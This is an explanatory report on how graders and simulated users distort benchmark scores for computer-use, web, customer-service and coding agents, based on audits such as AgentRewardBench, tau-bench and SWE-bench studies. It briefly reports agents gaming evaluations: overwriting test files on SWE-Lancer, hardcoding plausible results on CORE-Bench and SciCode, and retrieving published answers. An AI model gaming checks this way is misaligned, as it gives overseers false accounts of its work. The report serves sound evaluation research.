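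Computer Agent Arena replaces prepared instructions and checking scripts with users' own requests and judgements. A user chooses an operating system and a starting scenario, sets a task and watches two unnamed agents attempt it on separate machines. The user then says whether each agent completed the task correctly and which one did better. The requests may still differ from those people make at work, because someone trying out an agent has nothing at stake. Winning most comparisons also doesn't imply a high success rate, because an agent can do so while failing most of its tasks if the other agents fail more often.

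### The same tasks on people's own computers

All these tests ran on machines the testers prepared. None repeated the same tasks with the same agents on people's own computers, so they don't show how much scores differ between a virtual desktop and a real one. Opus 4.8 scored 83% on OSWorld-Verified and 21% on OSWorld 2.0, but both scores come from virtual machines, so the drop doesn't measure that difference either.

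OSWorld 2.0 shows that a high OSWorld score is no evidence that an agent can finish an hour of connected work. It can't show whether the agent would complete more or less of that work on a real computer. Real websites may block the agent, and a cluttered disk gives it more chances to pick the wrong file. But the computer's owner can answer questions, catch mistakes early and correct the last few details.

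Testers could measure the gap directly for tasks that need no website. They could copy the files for an OSWorld spreadsheet task onto volunteers' computers, run the agent there and in the virtual machine, and apply the same checking script to both results. The volunteers would have to accept that the agent might read or damage their own files.

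## How often automatic graders are wrong on web and desktop tasks

Using the same checking script on both machines would make that comparison fair, but mistakes in the script would distort both scores. Several teams have measured such mistakes by having people review runs that an automatic grader had already scored. These are paired comparisons, since both verdicts are on the same recorded run.

### Successful runs that WebArena's rules reject

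*AgentRewardBench* contains 1,302 recorded runs on five web benchmarks by agents built on four models. An expert reviewed each run. On a sample of WebArena tasks, the experts judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had succeeded 55.1% of the time, while its success rate under WebArena's official rules was 30.8%.

The published percentages imply these counts for all four agents' 310 WebArena runs:

| | Success according to people | Failure according to people |
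|---|---|---|
| Rules gave a pass | 64 | 17 |
| Rules gave a fail | 55 | 174 |

Precision, the share of a grader's passes that are correct, was 79% for WebArena's rules (64 of 81). Recall, the share of successful runs that a grader passes, was 54% (64 of 119). A pass was therefore fairly good evidence of success, but the rules missed almost half of the successful runs.

The 17 false passes raised the agents' combined score by 5.5 points, and the 55 false fails lowered it by 17.7. Together, these errors lowered the score from 38.4% to 26.1%.

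### An audit of 150 failed runs

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of error on a wider range of benchmarks. They found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong in 150 public runs marked as failures. The grader had rejected valid work in 10.7% of the runs, and the task was broken in 4.7%.

Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently labelled every run using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled the 74 runs where the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, plus 30 where they agreed. Neither group saw the models' labels or the other group's. Dong and colleagues used the human label when the two groups agreed and a majority vote when they didn't. For the other 46 runs, they used the label that both models had given.

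| Benchmark | Failures audited | Valid work rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

In one rejected WebArena run, the agent had correctly listed which five of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. One broken OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine, which has no battery. Dead search engines and CAPTCHAs broke tasks in AssistantBench, which has agents answer questions using the open web. The audit found no wrong verdicts in WorkArena, which tests agents on ServiceNow's business software. WorkArena's grader checks specific fields in the software's records, which probably leaves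 less room for disputes over wording.

The 95% confidence interval is 10.4% to 22.0% for all wrong verdicts, 6.7% to 16.6% for rejected work and 2.3% to 9.3% for broken tasks. The samples for single benchmarks are too small to rank the benchmarks with much confidence. The same method gives intervals of 0% to 14% for WorkArena and 10% to 42% for WebArena.

These intervals account only for sampling error, but the labels are uncertain too. On the 104 runs that both groups of people reviewed, one group found 20.2% of the verdicts wrong and the other found 13.5%. Those runs include all the ones on which the models disagreed, so people would probably agree more often on ordinary runs. Without screenshots, one model found 8 cases of rejected work instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

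The WebArena result is close to the one from *AgentRewardBench*, where 55 of 229 fail verdicts (24%) were wrong. But Dong and colleagues took their 93 web runs from that collection, so they rechecked some of the same runs and their result is not an independent replication.

The audit sampled only failures, so it can't measure how often the grader passed bad runs. The 15.3% error rate is a share of failures, so it doesn't mean that scores are 15.3 points too low. An agent that scores 60% on OSWorld fails 40% of the tasks, and if 14% of those failures are correct work that the grader rejected, as in the audit, the correction adds about 6 points. An agent that scores 90% can gain at most 10 points, but a much larger share of its failures may be wrong, because even a perfect agent can't pass a broken task.

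### GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks

False fails also affect newer models. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed GPT-5.5's failures on a 165-task subset of WebArena. They ran the model in four settings, all with a memory mechanism that updates notes after each action. Two settings added written instructions for many of the tasks, such as which menu to open for a sales report.

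| Setting | Step limit | Passed by the grader | Passed after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 15 | 49 | 58 |
| Memory and guide | 15 | 49 | 61 |
| Memory | 25 | 43 | 57 |
| Memory and guide | 25 | 51 | 63 |

The review added 5.5 to 8.5 points to each score. From the grader alone, a developer would have concluded that a higher step limit hurts the memory-only agent, because its passes fell from 49 to 43. After the review, the counts were 58 and 57, so nearly all of the apparent harm came from grading errors. The grader also gave the two 15-step settings the same number of passes, but the setting with the guide had three more after the review. That difference is too small to show that the guide helps, especially with only one run per task.

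Between 8% and 11% of GPT-5.5's fail verdicts were wrong, less than half the share in *AgentRewardBench*. The tasks, agents and reviewers all differ, so it's unclear why the share is lower. Because Gan and colleagues reviewed only failures, their corrections could only raise scores.

Some of the corrections depend on what counts as success. Gan and colleagues accepted correct answers with a different format or harmless extra text. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) treats an answer that ignores a stated format as a real failure. Both positions are reasonable, because a person who asks for a driving time can read "3h 24min" as easily as "204 minutes", but a program that expects a number can't process "3h 24min".

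### Agents that pass by doing nothing

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu, Jin and colleagues has two main requirements. An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should pass a run only if the agent completed the task. Of the ten benchmarks they examined, seven had problems with the first requirement and seven with the second.

One way to find such problems is to test an agent that does nothing. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, an agent that returned empty responses passed 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The empty responses passed because 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and on these tasks the grader passes any run that leaves the booking database unchanged. Another 2% require the reply to contain certain text from the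 database, so an agent that copied out the whole database would pass those too.

An agent with no skill can score 38%, but that doesn't mean a real agent's score is inflated by that much. An agent that reads the fare rules and correctly refuses the change deserves to pass, even though an agent that crashes before reading them passes too.

WebArena has similar faults. On its impossible tasks, the judging model accepted an empty reply. On some other tasks, the grader ignored irrelevant material around the right answer, so an agent could pass by listing several candidates. Zhu, Jin and colleagues estimate that these faults overstate performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. This is compatible with the finding that WebArena understates performance overall, because *AgentRewardBench* found false passes at roughly this rate and about three times as many false fails.

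Other benchmarks allowed much larger errors. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the work. CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, counted one type of attack as successful if a delay command appeared in the database log, even if the database never ran the command. This overstated performance by 32.5%. The unit tests that grade most coding benchmarks can also pass a faulty program or fail a correct one.

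Applying the checklist to OSWorld revealed false fails. Some of the benchmark's tasks in Chrome use real websites, and by 2025 changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that this lowered the Chrome score of UI-TARS, an open agent, by 28 points. Thirteen tasks are 28% of 46, so a loss that large would require the agent to have deserved a pass on all 13. The same 13 tasks account for 3.5 points of the score across all 369 OSWorld tasks.

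### Shortcuts in the agents' logs

A score also can't show how an agent reached a correct answer. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from AssistantBench and two scientific benchmarks, CORE-Bench and SciCode. In eight cases on AssistantBench, the agent found the stored answer online, in a copy of the benchmark or in a research paper, instead of working it out. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

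These passes are poor evidence of performance on real work, where nobody has published the answer in advance. Kapoor and colleagues checked by hand a sample of the transcripts that the model had flagged. This tests the precision of the search but not its recall, so the model may have missed other shortcuts.

Agents on AssistantBench are instructed not to guess, yet some scored higher by guessing from common patterns. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but gave no answer because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient. A user who needs reliable answers might prefer the cautious agent, but it scores lower on the benchmark. An agent that declines to answer also gets a zero, the same score as one that leaks a user's credit card details while trying to answer.

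The logs also contain evidence of unfair failures. In about 40% of the failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Agents often recover from such obstacles, so the obstacles may not have caused all of those failures. AssistantBench required a blank reply when the agent couldn't find the answer, but the harness required a reply with a field marked "false". Some agents then explained why they were abstaining, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

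One harness for τ-bench included tasks from the benchmark among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they discarded the results.

### Repairing WebArena's grader

*WebArena Verified* keeps WebArena's copied sites but, after an audit of all 812 tasks, clarifies ambiguous instructions and corrects faulty grading checks. On the one agent tested, these changes reduced false failures by about 11%.

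An agent now reports its result in a fixed format that includes the type of operation, a status and any data it found. The grader converts dates, prices and similar values to a standard form, so "Jan" and "January" match. It no longer searches for a phrase anywhere in the answer or uses a judging model. It checks the messages that the browser exchanged with the site instead of inspecting the final page. Testers can save these messages and grade old runs again without restarting the sites, which makes it easy to compare two graders on the same runs.

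The new format also removes some false passes. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation describes an agent that is asked to retrieve data but only opens the page containing it. The original grader passes this run because the agent reached the correct page, while the new one fails it because the agent never reported the data.

Stricter checks can cause new false failures. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that the new grader requires a specific browser request. An agent that makes the same change through the site's programming interface never sends that request, so it can fail even when the site ends up in the right state. To compare browser agents with agents that use the programming interface, the paper returned to WebArena's checks of answers and site state on 581 of the tasks, with the revised instructions.

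Published WebArena scores come from different tests. *Web$hell* (2026) used 789 of the 812 verified tasks because the other 23 needed a Wikipedia archive that could no longer be downloaded. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes a WebArena evaluation that includes a majority vote among five judging models, a kind of grading that WebArena Verified removed. Even the "Hard" subset of WebArena Verified has 137 tasks in the paper and 258 in the documentation.

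TIMEWARP, the benchmark with six versions of each site, reports an error when its grader malfunctions instead of recording a zero for the agent. Ishmam and Marino report that its grading scripts agreed with a judging model on 99.87% of verdicts. This is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because two automatic graders can make the same mistake.

### From a raw pass rate to a true success rate

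If testers know how often a grader errs, they can correct its scores. Let *a* be the false-pass rate, meaning the share of failed runs that the grader passes, and *b* the false-fail rate, the share of successful runs that it fails. An agent with a true success rate *t* then gets a raw pass rate of

*r* = *t*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *t*)*a*.

The first term counts the successes that the grader recognises, and the second counts the failures that it passes by mistake. Solving for *t* gives

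*t* = (*r* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

Suppose the raw pass rate is 50%, with a false-pass rate of 10% and a false-fail rate of 20%. The true success rate is 0.40 / 0.70, or 57%. In 1,000 runs, the grader would pass about 457 of the 571 successes and 43 of the 429 failures, which makes 500. Other error rates give quite different answers for the same raw score:

| False-pass rate | False-fail rate | True success rate |
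|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 20% | 57% |
| 20% | 10% | 43% |
| 8.9% | 46.2% | 92% |

The last row uses the error rates of WebArena's rules in *AgentRewardBench*, where they passed 17 of 191 failures and rejected 55 of 119 successes. At these rates, a perfect agent would score only 54%. If an agent scores higher, the grader must be rejecting fewer of its successes, so error rates measured on one set of agents can't safely be applied to another.

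False passes and false fails cancel out when the true success rate is *a* / (*a* + *b*), which is 16% for WebArena's rules. The rules overstate the success rates of agents below that level and understate those of agents above it. They therefore also make progress look slower than it is, since a 10-point rise in true success raises the score by only about 4.5 points.

When a grader's false passes and false failures cancel out, as in WebJudge's score for Operator, they have little effect on the estimated success rate, but they still matter to someone deciding which tasks to give the agent.

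Correcting scores for grader errors also magnifies chance variation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw score on the 78 sampled tasks has a standard error of about 5 points. The correction formula for WebArena's rules divides this by 0.449, which raises it to about 12 points, even before allowing for uncertainty in the error rates.

### When grading errors change the order

If a grader's false positive and false negative rates are the same for every agent and add up to less than 100%, the expected scores still rank the agents correctly. However, the differences between scores shrink, so chance can more easily reverse the order of two close agents. If the error rates differ between agents, the expected scores themselves can rank the agents wrongly. This can happen when one agent writes full sentences where the grader expects a single word.

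On the WebArena sample in *AgentRewardBench*, people and the official rules disagreed about which agent came second. The last column applies the correction with the same error rates for all four agents:

| Agent's model | People | Official rules | Rules, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 45.9% |
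| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 21.2% |

The correction brings three of the agents closer to the human figures but leaves Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o. It makes Qwen's score less accurate because the rules were more lenient toward Qwen than toward the other agents. Fixing the order would require a separate error rate for each agent, which means having people review a sample of each agent's passes and failures. Qwen led by only three tasks under the rules, so chance may have contributed to the reversal.

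Differences in grading can also distort a comparison between copied and live sites. When people judged the runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 55.1% on WebArena's copied sites and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 scored 56.3% on Online-Mind2Web's live sites, although the tasks and harnesses differed. WebArena's rules gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 30.8%, and comparing that score with the human-judged 56.3% would make Claude appear about 25 points better on live sites.

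## Simulated customers replaced by people: τ-bench

In τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents, a language model plays the customer. Two teams replaced that model with people and kept the agent, the tasks and the grader the same, so their results are easier to interpret than most comparisons of copied websites with live ones, where the tasks usually changed along with the sites.

### How a conversation becomes a pass or a fail

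Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, launched τ-bench in June 2024 with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In one shop task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar full-size, backlit one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no such keyboard, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent can't see these preferences. It has a written policy, tools for looking up and changing orders, and whatever the customer tells it.

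When the conversation ends, a script compares the shop's database with the single expected state, so an agent that orders the wrong keyboard fails even if the customer is satisfied. The script also checks that the agent's messages contain any facts it had to give the customer, such as a refund amount.

### Eighteen shop tasks in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people play the customer in 18 of the shop tasks, with an agent built on GPT-4o. They recruited about 40 participants for most groups, which they defined by country, age and, in the United States, English dialect. Each participant completed four tasks.

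The team first ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. To cover easy and hard tasks equally, they then picked three tasks at each of six success rates: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The selection therefore fixes the simulated success rate on these 18 tasks at 50%, compared with 67.8% on all 115 shop tasks.

With US participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, about five points less than with the simulated customer. The gap depended heavily on who the customer was:

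| Participants | Success rate | Difference from simulated 50% |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | +0.6 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | −10.6 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | −3.8 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | −6.5 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | −6.3 points |

The 11-point difference between the two US groups remained statistically significant after the team adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. One group was entirely white and the other entirely Black, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of dialect. The differences between countries could be due to chance.

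The score also depended on which model played the customer. With the same GPT-4o agent on all 115 tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was. A developer could gain about nine points by switching the customer model, without improving the agent. Seshadri and colleagues couldn't tell whether the score was higher because Sonnet 4.5 was a more capable customer or because it had seen the tasks in training.

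The team also read 45 failed conversations of each kind to decide who was at fault. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent alone in 22 and the customer alone in 18. With people, they blamed the agent in 11 and the customer in 28, often because the person misunderstood the instructions or followed only part of them. Real customers can be vague too, but they know what they want without reading instructions. Some of these failures would probably not happen in a real shop, so the 45.2% success rate may be too low.

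### Calibration error, and how much of it is chance

A small difference in average success can hide large differences on particular tasks. Seshadri and colleagues therefore report an expected calibration error. For each difficulty level *i*, let *s*ᵢ be the success rate with simulated customers, *h*ᵢ the rate with people and *w*ᵢ the share of the human conversations at that level. The calibration error is

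*E* = Σ *w*ᵢ |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|.

In a hypothetical example with three levels and equally many conversations at each, an agent succeeds 0%, 50% and 100% of the time with simulated customers, but 30%, 40% and 80% with people. Both sets average 50%, but the calibration error is (30 + 10 + 20) / 3, or 20 points, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

For the US participants, the mismatch was 15.1 points. The largest mismatches were on the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with the simulated customer but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and on tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer but 39.0% with people. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation understates success on the hardest tasks and overstates it on moderately difficult ones.

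The first half of that conclusion is shaky, because the tasks counted as hardest were those the agent happened to fail in the simulated runs. An agent that passes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵). If the team had rerun the selected tasks with the same simulated customer, the agent would have passed some of them.

The size of this rebound depends on how difficulty varies across the benchmark. If long-run success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a task that passed *k* of five runs would have an expected success rate of (*k* + 1)/7. Tasks that failed all five runs would pass 14% of the time on average, and tasks that passed all five would pass 86% of the time. Under this assumption, even a perfect simulator would show a calibration error of about 8.6 points. The measured error for speakers of Standard American English was 11.7 points.

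The 30.8% with people is still well above 14%, but that level has only three tasks, so one task that people handle much better could account for the difference. Chance selection can't explain the shortfall at the 60% level, where the formula predicts 57%, though that level also has only three tasks.

The same problem affects a follow-up test, in which the team told the simulated customer to use fewer polite phrases and reran the 18 tasks. Eleven tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which Seshadri and colleagues take as evidence that difficulty depends on the prompt. But under the same assumption of evenly spread success rates, about 11 would have moved even with the original prompt. Overall success fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, or three fewer successes in 90 runs.

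### 451 people and 31 simulated customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, run at Carnegie Mellon University on all 165 tasks with a GPT-5.2 agent. The team collected three human conversations per task from 451 people in the United States, then ran the same agent with 31 language models as customers. They based each task's difficulty on its average across all 31 models, which makes the chance rebound much less of a problem.

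The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people, give or take about four points. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers. The highest rate among the 31 simulators was 77.8%, 14 points above the rate with people. Half of the simulators had a calibration error of 12.3 points or less. The gap between the average success rates with simulated and human customers can't exceed that error, so for these simulators the two rates were within about 12 points of each other.

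Other researchers had fine-tuned four models to imitate people or play characters. When any of these models played the customer, the success rate was lower than with human customers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complex instructions rather than to greater realism. One of the four sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

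The human figure may be a little high. The team used a model to check whether each participant had played the role properly and answered the survey responsibly, and kept only the conversations that passed. That filter probably removed some people who were confused or impatient, as some real customers are.

### How the simulated customers behaved

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer gave a name and postcode without writing a full sentence, supplied other details only when asked, and took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, thanked the agent and finished in three turns. In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking, which was for a different trip. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice, whereas GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to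 add three bags to that booking.

About 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% contained a polite phrase, compared with 15% of people's. GPT-4o also changed its approach or suggested an alternative in 19% of its messages, about twice as often as people did. People more often accused the agent or complained. Zhou and colleagues counted these reactions by matching words across all messages, not just those that followed an agent's mistake, so the figures are a rough guide to how customers respond to errors.

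The team argues that cooperative simulated customers put the agent in an "easy mode". An agent that receives all the details at the start doesn't have to ask for them, and a patient customer gives it more chances to recover. This is plausible, but the study didn't vary these habits one at a time to see how much each contributes to the higher success rate.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into the User-Sim Index, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a simulated customer resembles people. The index is the unweighted average of six parts. Four measure the customer's behaviour: its writing style, how much information it puts in each message, how it handles uncertainty and questions, and how it reacts to errors. The fifth is 100 minus the calibration error in points, and the sixth is how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

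Each measure of behaviour compares the model's value *M* with the human value *H* using the formula

200 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

Equal values score 100. For polite phrases, GPT-4o's 49.0% against people's 15.3% scores 48, and for very short messages, 1.0% against 29.0% scores 7.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index, 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The calibration errors put the simulators in a very different order:

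| Customer | Style | Information | User-Sim Index | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 92.7 | 8.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 76.0 | 11.9 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.5 | 17.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 71.2 | 9.6 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 60.3 | 8.1 points |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks 28th of 31 on the index, but when it played the customer, the agent's success rate matched the human results as closely as a second group of people did. GPT-5.1 ranks fourth but was much worse at predicting success. Similarly, two simulated search users that seemed about equally human ranked search systems very differently. For forecasting an agent's success rate, a simulator's calibration error is therefore a better guide than its overall index score, of which it makes up only a sixth.

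### Satisfied customers and the database check

After each conversation, the participants said whether the agent had completed the task. They judged 70.6% of the runs that failed the database check (about 127 of 180) to be successful, and 33% of the runs that passed it (about 104 of 315) to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. They were no more likely to judge a run successful if it had passed the check than if it had failed.

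The 70.6% is not a rate of false fails, because participants could see some of the agent's steps but not the expected final database. They might not notice that a refund had gone to the wrong card, or they might be pleased with a refund that the airline's policy forbids. Some disagreements about passes are not grading errors either. When participants said that policy had prevented the task and the agent had explained this clearly, 81% of the runs passed, which is the right result for a correct refusal.

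Zhou and colleagues conclude that the database check captures almost nothing of how customers experience the service. A shop needs both measures, because an agent can update the database correctly and still leave customers unwilling to return, or satisfy a customer while sending the wrong item.

Language models were also poor substitutes for the survey. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations, it scored the agent much higher than people did on seeming human, higher on willingness to use it again, and slightly lower on completing the task.

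### Wrong answer keys

Some of the disagreement comes from faults in the tasks. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon, gives two examples of tasks that an agent fails if it follows the policy. In a shop task, the expected solution exchanges an item for the identical item, although the policy requires a different option. In an airline task, the expected solution gives the customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, but the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer doesn't want to do.

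Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a results page from a leaderboard project at Princeton University, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. These include wrong answer keys, ambiguous requests, and bookings on past dates that make the requested change impossible. Princeton HAL now uses the other 26 tasks for its main results.

People and simulated customers had the same tasks, so these faults don't obviously favor either, but they can make the gap between them look smaller. If no agent could pass the 24 faulty airline tasks, the 14-point gap over all 165 tasks would be nearly 17 points over the remaining 141.

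Amazon released a corrected version of the benchmark, and Sierra has since released its own repairs. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, includes fixes from outside audits. It has more than 75 fixes, according to EvalScope, a testing tool that supports it. Sierra reports that the best text agents, including GPT-5.2, score about 85%. That score isn't directly comparable to the 63.6% with people, because Zhou and colleagues used the original tasks.

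Harder tasks lower the score far more than human customers do. Sierra added a banking domain where the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. GPT-5.2 passed about 25% of these tasks with a simulated customer.

### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both teams found that simulated customers are much more polite than people, and that agents usually did worse with people. The drop was about 5 points for US participants in one study and up to 14 points in the other. The studies used different agents, tasks and participants, so there is no reason to expect the drops to match.

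The two studies also differ on how much simulated customers write. Seshadri and colleagues found that messages and conversations were about as long with GPT-4o as with people, while Zhou and colleagues describe simulators as too wordy. GPT-4o's calibration error against the US participants was 15.1 points in the first study and 9.6 in the second. The lower figure is probably more reliable, since it is based on 165 tasks instead of 18 and the difficulty levels don't come from GPT-4o's own runs. It is also close to the 8.1-point difference between one group of people and another.

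Neither study can show whether τ-bench ranks agents correctly, because each tested only one agent with people. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their work with an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only with simulated customers. They recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Until someone does this, a company choosing between two agents has evidence that simulated scores are often too high, but no evidence on whether they favour the wrong agent.

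The ranking could be wrong if an agent relies on the customer to catch its mistakes. Cuadron and colleagues' system, SABER, asks the customer to confirm each change before the agent makes it. Together with reminders of the rules and a trimmed conversation history, this raised one open model's score on the airline tasks by 28% in relative terms. But the customer was simulated, and a person in a hurry might say yes without reading, which would make the gain smaller.

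### Attempts to build a better simulated customer

Simulated customers also make mistakes that lower an agent's score. Reviewers for *τ²-Bench* (2025), Sierra's second version of the benchmark, found at least one customer mistake in 40% of shop conversations and 47% of airline conversations. The mistake was serious enough to prevent the agent from completing the task in 12% of shop conversations and 13% of airline conversations. Sierra's *τ²-bench* announcement mentions customers who ended the conversation too early or left out a requirement.

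To reduce the simulated customer's mistakes, Sierra gave it less room to improvise. In a new set of telecom tasks, the customer has a simulated phone and reports its actual settings. The customer made mistakes in only 16% of these conversations. This makes it more accurate but not necessarily more realistic, since people often misread their own phone settings.

Zhou and colleagues tried a more detailed prompt on 50 tasks, telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points, so the benchmark score became a worse prediction.

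To test voice agents, Sierra simulates callers who have accents, interrupt, and call from noisy places on poor connections. Three commercial voice agents passed 31–51% of the tasks with clean audio and 26–38% under these conditions. By April 2026 the best voice agent had reached 67%, according to Sierra.

Two papers from October 2026 report more convincing simulated customers. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, a benchmark for handling complaints, people with at least two years of experience in service work rated 200 simulated conversations and gave them an average of 4.12 out of 5 for realism. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* trains a simulated caller by rewarding it for matching a profile. A judging model then scores the caller's realism, partly on the criteria used as rewards, so high scores on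 those criteria are to be expected. The paper also tests whether the simulated callers expose weaknesses in a fixed customer service agent. This test is closer to what a benchmark needs than a realism rating, but callers that expose weaknesses don't necessarily predict how often the agent would succeed with people. The 31 models on τ-bench showed that a realistic manner doesn't necessarily predict this either.

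### Customers who give up

Using paid participants instead of simulated customers still leaves out part of real customer service. Seshadri and colleagues told their participants to complete every request in the instructions, but a real customer can lose patience, decide that a return isn't worth the trouble and leave.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model a real conversation up to a certain point and had it write the customer's next message. A second model rated both that message and the real one from 0 (resisting the sale) to 4 (deciding to buy).

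On average, the simulated messages scored only 0.09 points too high for customers who eventually paid, but 0.40 points too high for those who didn't. The customers who didn't pay showed resistance in 25.1% of their real messages but only 13.5% of the simulated ones, and suggested they were considering the purchase in 21.9% of the real messages but 40.1% of the simulated ones. When a real customer wrote that they were busy and then went silent, the simulated one tended to ask about the price.

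Telling the model that it could be uninterested or impatient cut the average error to a fifth but barely changed the difference between the two groups. The model also became less keen when it played customers who in reality went on to buy. A language model classified the messages, but Chen got a similar result with a classifier from a different model family.

The problem is most serious for sales agents, who must persuade people who may not want to buy. Someone who contacts a shop about a broken lamp has more reason to stay, so the effect on τ-bench is probably smaller. It could raise or lower the score. A customer who leaves before an exchange is complete causes a failure, but leaving early can produce a pass on tasks where the database should stay unchanged. Such passes should be rarer in the shop tasks than in the airline tasks, since the do-nothing agent that Zhu, Jin and colleagues tested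 passed only 6% of the shop tasks.

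## Code patches that pass the tests: SWE-bench and the maintainers' review

The people who played customers on τ-bench often disagreed with the database check about whether the agent had succeeded. In programming, the automatic check is usually a set of unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one. In an open-source project, a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, must also merge the change into the main code before it takes effect. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, asked maintainers to review code that had already passed the tests. The tests and the maintainers assessed the same code, so the gap between the two scores comes from the grading.

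### Old bug reports and hidden tests

The code came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a written report of a problem that somebody has since fixed. The testers give the agent the text of the issue and a frozen copy of the code from before the fix. The agent reads and edits the files, and its changes make up a patch.

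OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a task from Django, a framework for building websites. According to the issue, the login function shouldn't query the database when there is no username to look up. The programmer who fixed it added a check that ends the function early if the username or password is missing. A script grades an agent's patch by running two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second passes on the old code and must still pass afterwards, in case the patch has broken something else. The patch has to pass every test in both sets.

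SWE-bench uses a frozen copy of the project's own code, so it is more faithful than an imitation shop or bank. It leaves out the discussion with the person who reported the problem and the maintainers' review. The tasks are also an unusual selection. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that a fix could be included only if a maintainer had merged it and it came with tests, which favours small, self-contained bugs. OpenAI then had programmers check 1,699 candidates and kept the 500 with the clearest descriptions and fairest tests. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 programmers took part, and three reviewed each task.

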